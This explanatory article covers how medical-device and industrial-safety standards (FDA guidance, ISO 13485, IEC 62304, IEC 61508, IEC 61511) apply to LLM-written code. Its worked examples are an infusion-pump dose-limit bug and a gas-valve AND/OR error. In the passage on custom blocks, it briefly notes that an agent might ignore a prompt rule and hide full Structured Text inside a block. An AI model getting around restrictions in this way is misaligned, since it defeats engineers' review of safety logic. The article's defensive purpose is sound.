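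Suppose a company uses an LLM to write two programs, one to control the steriliser in its factory and one to control the infusion pumps it sells. The guidance applies to the steriliser program because it is part of production. It also applies to development tools that support production software, for example by testing it. It doesn't cover how to verify the pump's code.

The FDA considers production software a "high process risk" if its failure could foreseeably lead to a quality problem that compromises safety. Such software needs more evidence. Software that controls a temperature essential to a device's safety is normally in this group. Human checks can change the classification, as in the FDA's example of a system that orders materials and delivers them to the production line. The risk is high if the system also inspects the materials, but not if a qualified person inspects them before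 use.

A manufacturer could sensibly apply the same reasoning to an LLM that writes code for the pump, but the guidance does not cover that use. In section 6 of its older guidance on software validation, which the Johner Institute quotes, the FDA stated that tools used to design, build and test the software in a device needed validation. The 2026 guidance supersedes that section, and its description of development tools concerns production and quality-system software.

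The legal requirement still applies, however. A new version of the FDA's quality regulation took effect on 2 February 2026. It removed most of the old text, including the section on production controls, and incorporated ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for medical device quality systems. The FDA considers the two sets of requirements substantially similar overall. ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to validate software used in the quality system, with effort proportionate to the risk.

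Design and development are part of that quality system, so a strict inspector could expect a manufacturer that uses an LLM to write device code to validate the model for that specific use. If engineers review and test everything the model writes, it is being used for drafting, and the validation could be fairly modest. If the manufacturer accepts code without review, it would have to show that the model can be trusted to write it, which would be as hard as qualifying the model under DO-330.

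For Class B and C software, IEC 62304 also requires the manufacturer to control the tools and settings that could affect the software and to document how it produced each release. A manufacturer that uses an online model should at least record the model's name and version, the request and the date. It may never be able to generate the same code again, so it also has to keep the code itself under version control.

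### One change to an infusion pump

A hypothetical pump delivers an opioid painkiller. The drug has always come in one strength, 1 milligram per millilitre, and the pump limits flow to 10 millilitres an hour. The manufacturer now wants to support a second strength, 5 milligrams per millilitre, and to lower the limit to 8 milligrams an hour. An overdose can stop a patient's breathing, so with no other protection the software is in Class C.

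The quantity to limit is now the dose:

dose (mg/h) = flow (mL/h) × concentration (mg/mL)

An engineer asks a model to "reduce the maximum to 8", and the model changes one number:

```c
if (flow > 8.0f) {
    reject_setting();
}
```

The code compares the flow, not the dose, with the new limit. It compiles, and it gives the right answer at the old concentration because one millilitre then contains one milligram.

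| Concentration | Flow | Dose | Correct response | Generated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mg/mL | 8 mL/h | 8 mg/h | Accept | Accept |
| 1 mg/mL | 9 mL/h | 9 mg/h | Reject | Reject |
| 5 mg/mL | 1 mL/h | 5 mg/h | Accept | Accept |
| 5 mg/mL | 2 mL/h | 10 mg/h | Reject | **Accept** |
| 5 mg/mL | 8 mL/h | 40 mg/h | Reject | **Accept** |

In the last case the pump would deliver five times the permitted dose. The correct condition is `flow * concentration > 8.0f`.

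The next table shows the change at each activity in IEC's list. IEC 62304 does not require a person to do any of them, so the right-hand column is partly a recommendation. ISO 13485 does involve people, because design review records must identify the participants.

| Activity | What a model may draft | Evidence a person should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse the change | A list of the requirements, code and hazards it affects | A reasoned decision about the risk of overdose |
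| Requirement | Wording, with units and the response at exactly 8 mg/h | Medical grounds for the limit, and approval |
| Detailed design | A description of the calculation | Approval after checking the units |
| Code | The new condition | A review by an engineer who can explain it |
| Unit and integration tests | Test code and a choice of inputs | Expected results worked out from the requirement |
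| System tests | Scripts and a summary | Results from a real pump, including measured doses |
| Release | A table linking requirements to tests | A signed decision on any known faults |

The first two activities do the most to prevent this fault. If the requirement gives the limit in milligrams an hour and mentions both strengths, a reviewer can check the code against it. A model can help by flagging that "8" has no unit. But it can't establish that 8 milligrams is medically right, and if it generates a made-up clinical reason, the record will be worse than if the reason were missing.

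Reviewers should also check for changes beyond the request. StarFish Medical's main concern about coding assistants is that they disturb existing functions while making other changes. If a one-line request produces edits in the alarm code, those edits need an explanation, and the manufacturer has to repeat the tests for everything they could affect.

After all these steps, the manufacturer must still validate the pump as a whole before selling the new version, for example by checking that nurses understand the rejection message. In the US, it must also decide whether it needs a new 510(k), the submission through which many devices get clearance. According to IntuitionLabs, FDA guidance requires one for a software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, even if the usual tests succeed. A new limit on an opioid dose could easily have such an effect.

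### Tool classes in IEC 61508

In a factory or refinery, a safety function brings equipment to a safe state when something goes wrong, for example by closing a gas valve when the pressure gets too high. It usually runs on a safety PLC, separate from the controller that runs the plant day to day. The general standard for such systems is IEC 61508, which grades safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Its parts on software and definitions date from 2010, and a specification listed by DIN (2026), the German standards body, still refers to those editions.

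IEC 61508 sorts development tools by the effect their output can have on the program that runs in the safety system.

| Class | Effect of the tool | Usual example | Example with an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Its output can't contribute to the executable code | Text editor | Explaining a standard to a new engineer |
| T2 | It can miss a fault but can't introduce one | Test coverage tool | Reviewing code that an engineer wrote |
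| T3 | Its output can contribute, directly or indirectly, to the executable code | Compiler | Writing Structured Text or ladder |

An LLM that writes code for a safety function is therefore a T3 tool. It is still T3 if an engineer reads every line, because the LLM determines whether a condition contains AND or OR, and a reviewer can miss a wrong one. A text editor, which is only T1, has no influence on that logic.

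For T2 and T3 tools, the standard requires documentation that clearly defines how the tool behaves, and an assessment of how it could fail and how far the project relies on it. A T3 tool also needs evidence that it conforms to its documentation, such as validation tests and a record of successful use. New versions need to be qualified too, though a team may reuse earlier evidence if the differences are small enough. An LLM has no equivalent of the language definition that a compiler must conform to, which also makes an LLM hard to qualify under DO-330.

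When this evidence is missing, IEC 61508 still allows the tool to be used if the team has effective measures to control failures caused by the tool's faults. The standard's example is to generate two different versions of the code, so that the running system can detect when one of them is faulty. Two versions from the same model would be a weak safeguard, because they could share a mistake. An engineer could write the second version, but that would use up most of the time the model had saved.

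A simpler plan is to have the model draft the code, then review and test it as fully as if an engineer had written it. The independent assessor decides whether this satisfies the rules for T3 tools, so a team should ask before it starts. DO-178C is clearer on this point, since a team that verifies all of a tool's output doesn't have to qualify the tool.

### Languages of limited variability

Refineries and chemical plants mostly follow IEC 61511, which applies the principles of IEC 61508 to the process industries. It distinguishes languages by how much freedom they give the programmer. In a limited-variability language, such as ladder diagram or function block diagram, the programmer combines ready-made library functions to meet the safety requirements. In a full-variability language, such as C or Ada, the programmer can write almost anything. Structured Text is harder to place, because a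 restricted version with approved blocks gives the programmer much less freedom than the full language with loops and arrays.

IEC 61511 has its own rules for programs in limited-variability languages but refers developers who use full-variability languages to the more demanding software requirements of IEC 61508. The lighter treatment makes sense because a ladder program made from approved blocks has no pointers that can corrupt memory, and an endless loop is much harder to write. The manufacturer has already tested the blocks, and a process engineer who has never written C can read the diagram and compare it with the plant.

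When a model writes ladder logic, the engineering software still enforces the language's limits. Such a language therefore prevents most of the same errors whether a person or a model writes the program, but it can't prevent either from combining correct blocks incorrectly.

Suppose two sensors watch the pressure in a gas line, and the valve must close if either detects high pressure. As with a normally closed stop button, each sensor's signal is true while the pressure is normal, so a broken wire also closes the valve. The correct logic is:

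Valve_Open := Pressure_OK_1 AND Pressure_OK_2

Given the words "either sensor", a model might use OR. The valve would then stay open until both sensors had detected the problem. The diagram would look ordinary because AND and OR are both approved blocks.

The effect on safety is large. Suppose each sensor has a 2% chance of missing high pressure, and that the two fail independently. With AND, the valve stays open only if both miss it:

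0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

With OR, it stays open if at least one misses it:

1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.0396

The function is now about 99 times as likely to fail when it is needed. For functions that are rarely needed, SIL 3 allows a failure probability between 0.0001 and 0.001, and SIL 1 allows one between 0.01 and 0.1. Based on the sensors alone, one wrong block has moved the function from the SIL 3 range to the SIL 1 range. A test that raises the pressure at both sensors together would miss the fault, but testing them one at a time would expose it.

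People make this mistake too. But limited-variability languages were meant to let someone who knows the plant build the logic, and building it forces that person to think about each signal. If a model builds it, the engineer only has to approve a diagram that already looks finished. Generation therefore leaves the technical protection mostly intact but weakens the protection that comes from the engineer thinking through the logic, particularly if a model produces hundreds of rungs and the engineer has only an afternoon to read them.

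A model can also bypass the technical limits if the software lets it create new blocks. It could put 200 lines of full Structured Text inside a custom block, and the ladder diagram would show only a box with a few connections. The plant's engineers could no longer check the logic by reading the diagram. A team can prevent this by allowing only approved blocks and enforcing that rule in the engineering software rather than in the prompt, which an agent might not follow. Rockwell has gone further by not letting its assistant modify safety code.

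PLCWorld's results can't show how well models would do under these restrictions, because its programs were in Structured Text and its violation rates are not the failure probabilities that a SIL requires. A more useful experiment would give a model a list of approved blocks and a written description of what should trip the plant, then test how the resulting program responds to each sensor separately and in combination. For a function with ten on-off inputs and no timers or stored values, a computer could check all 1,024 cases against a table that a process engineer had filled in or reviewed.
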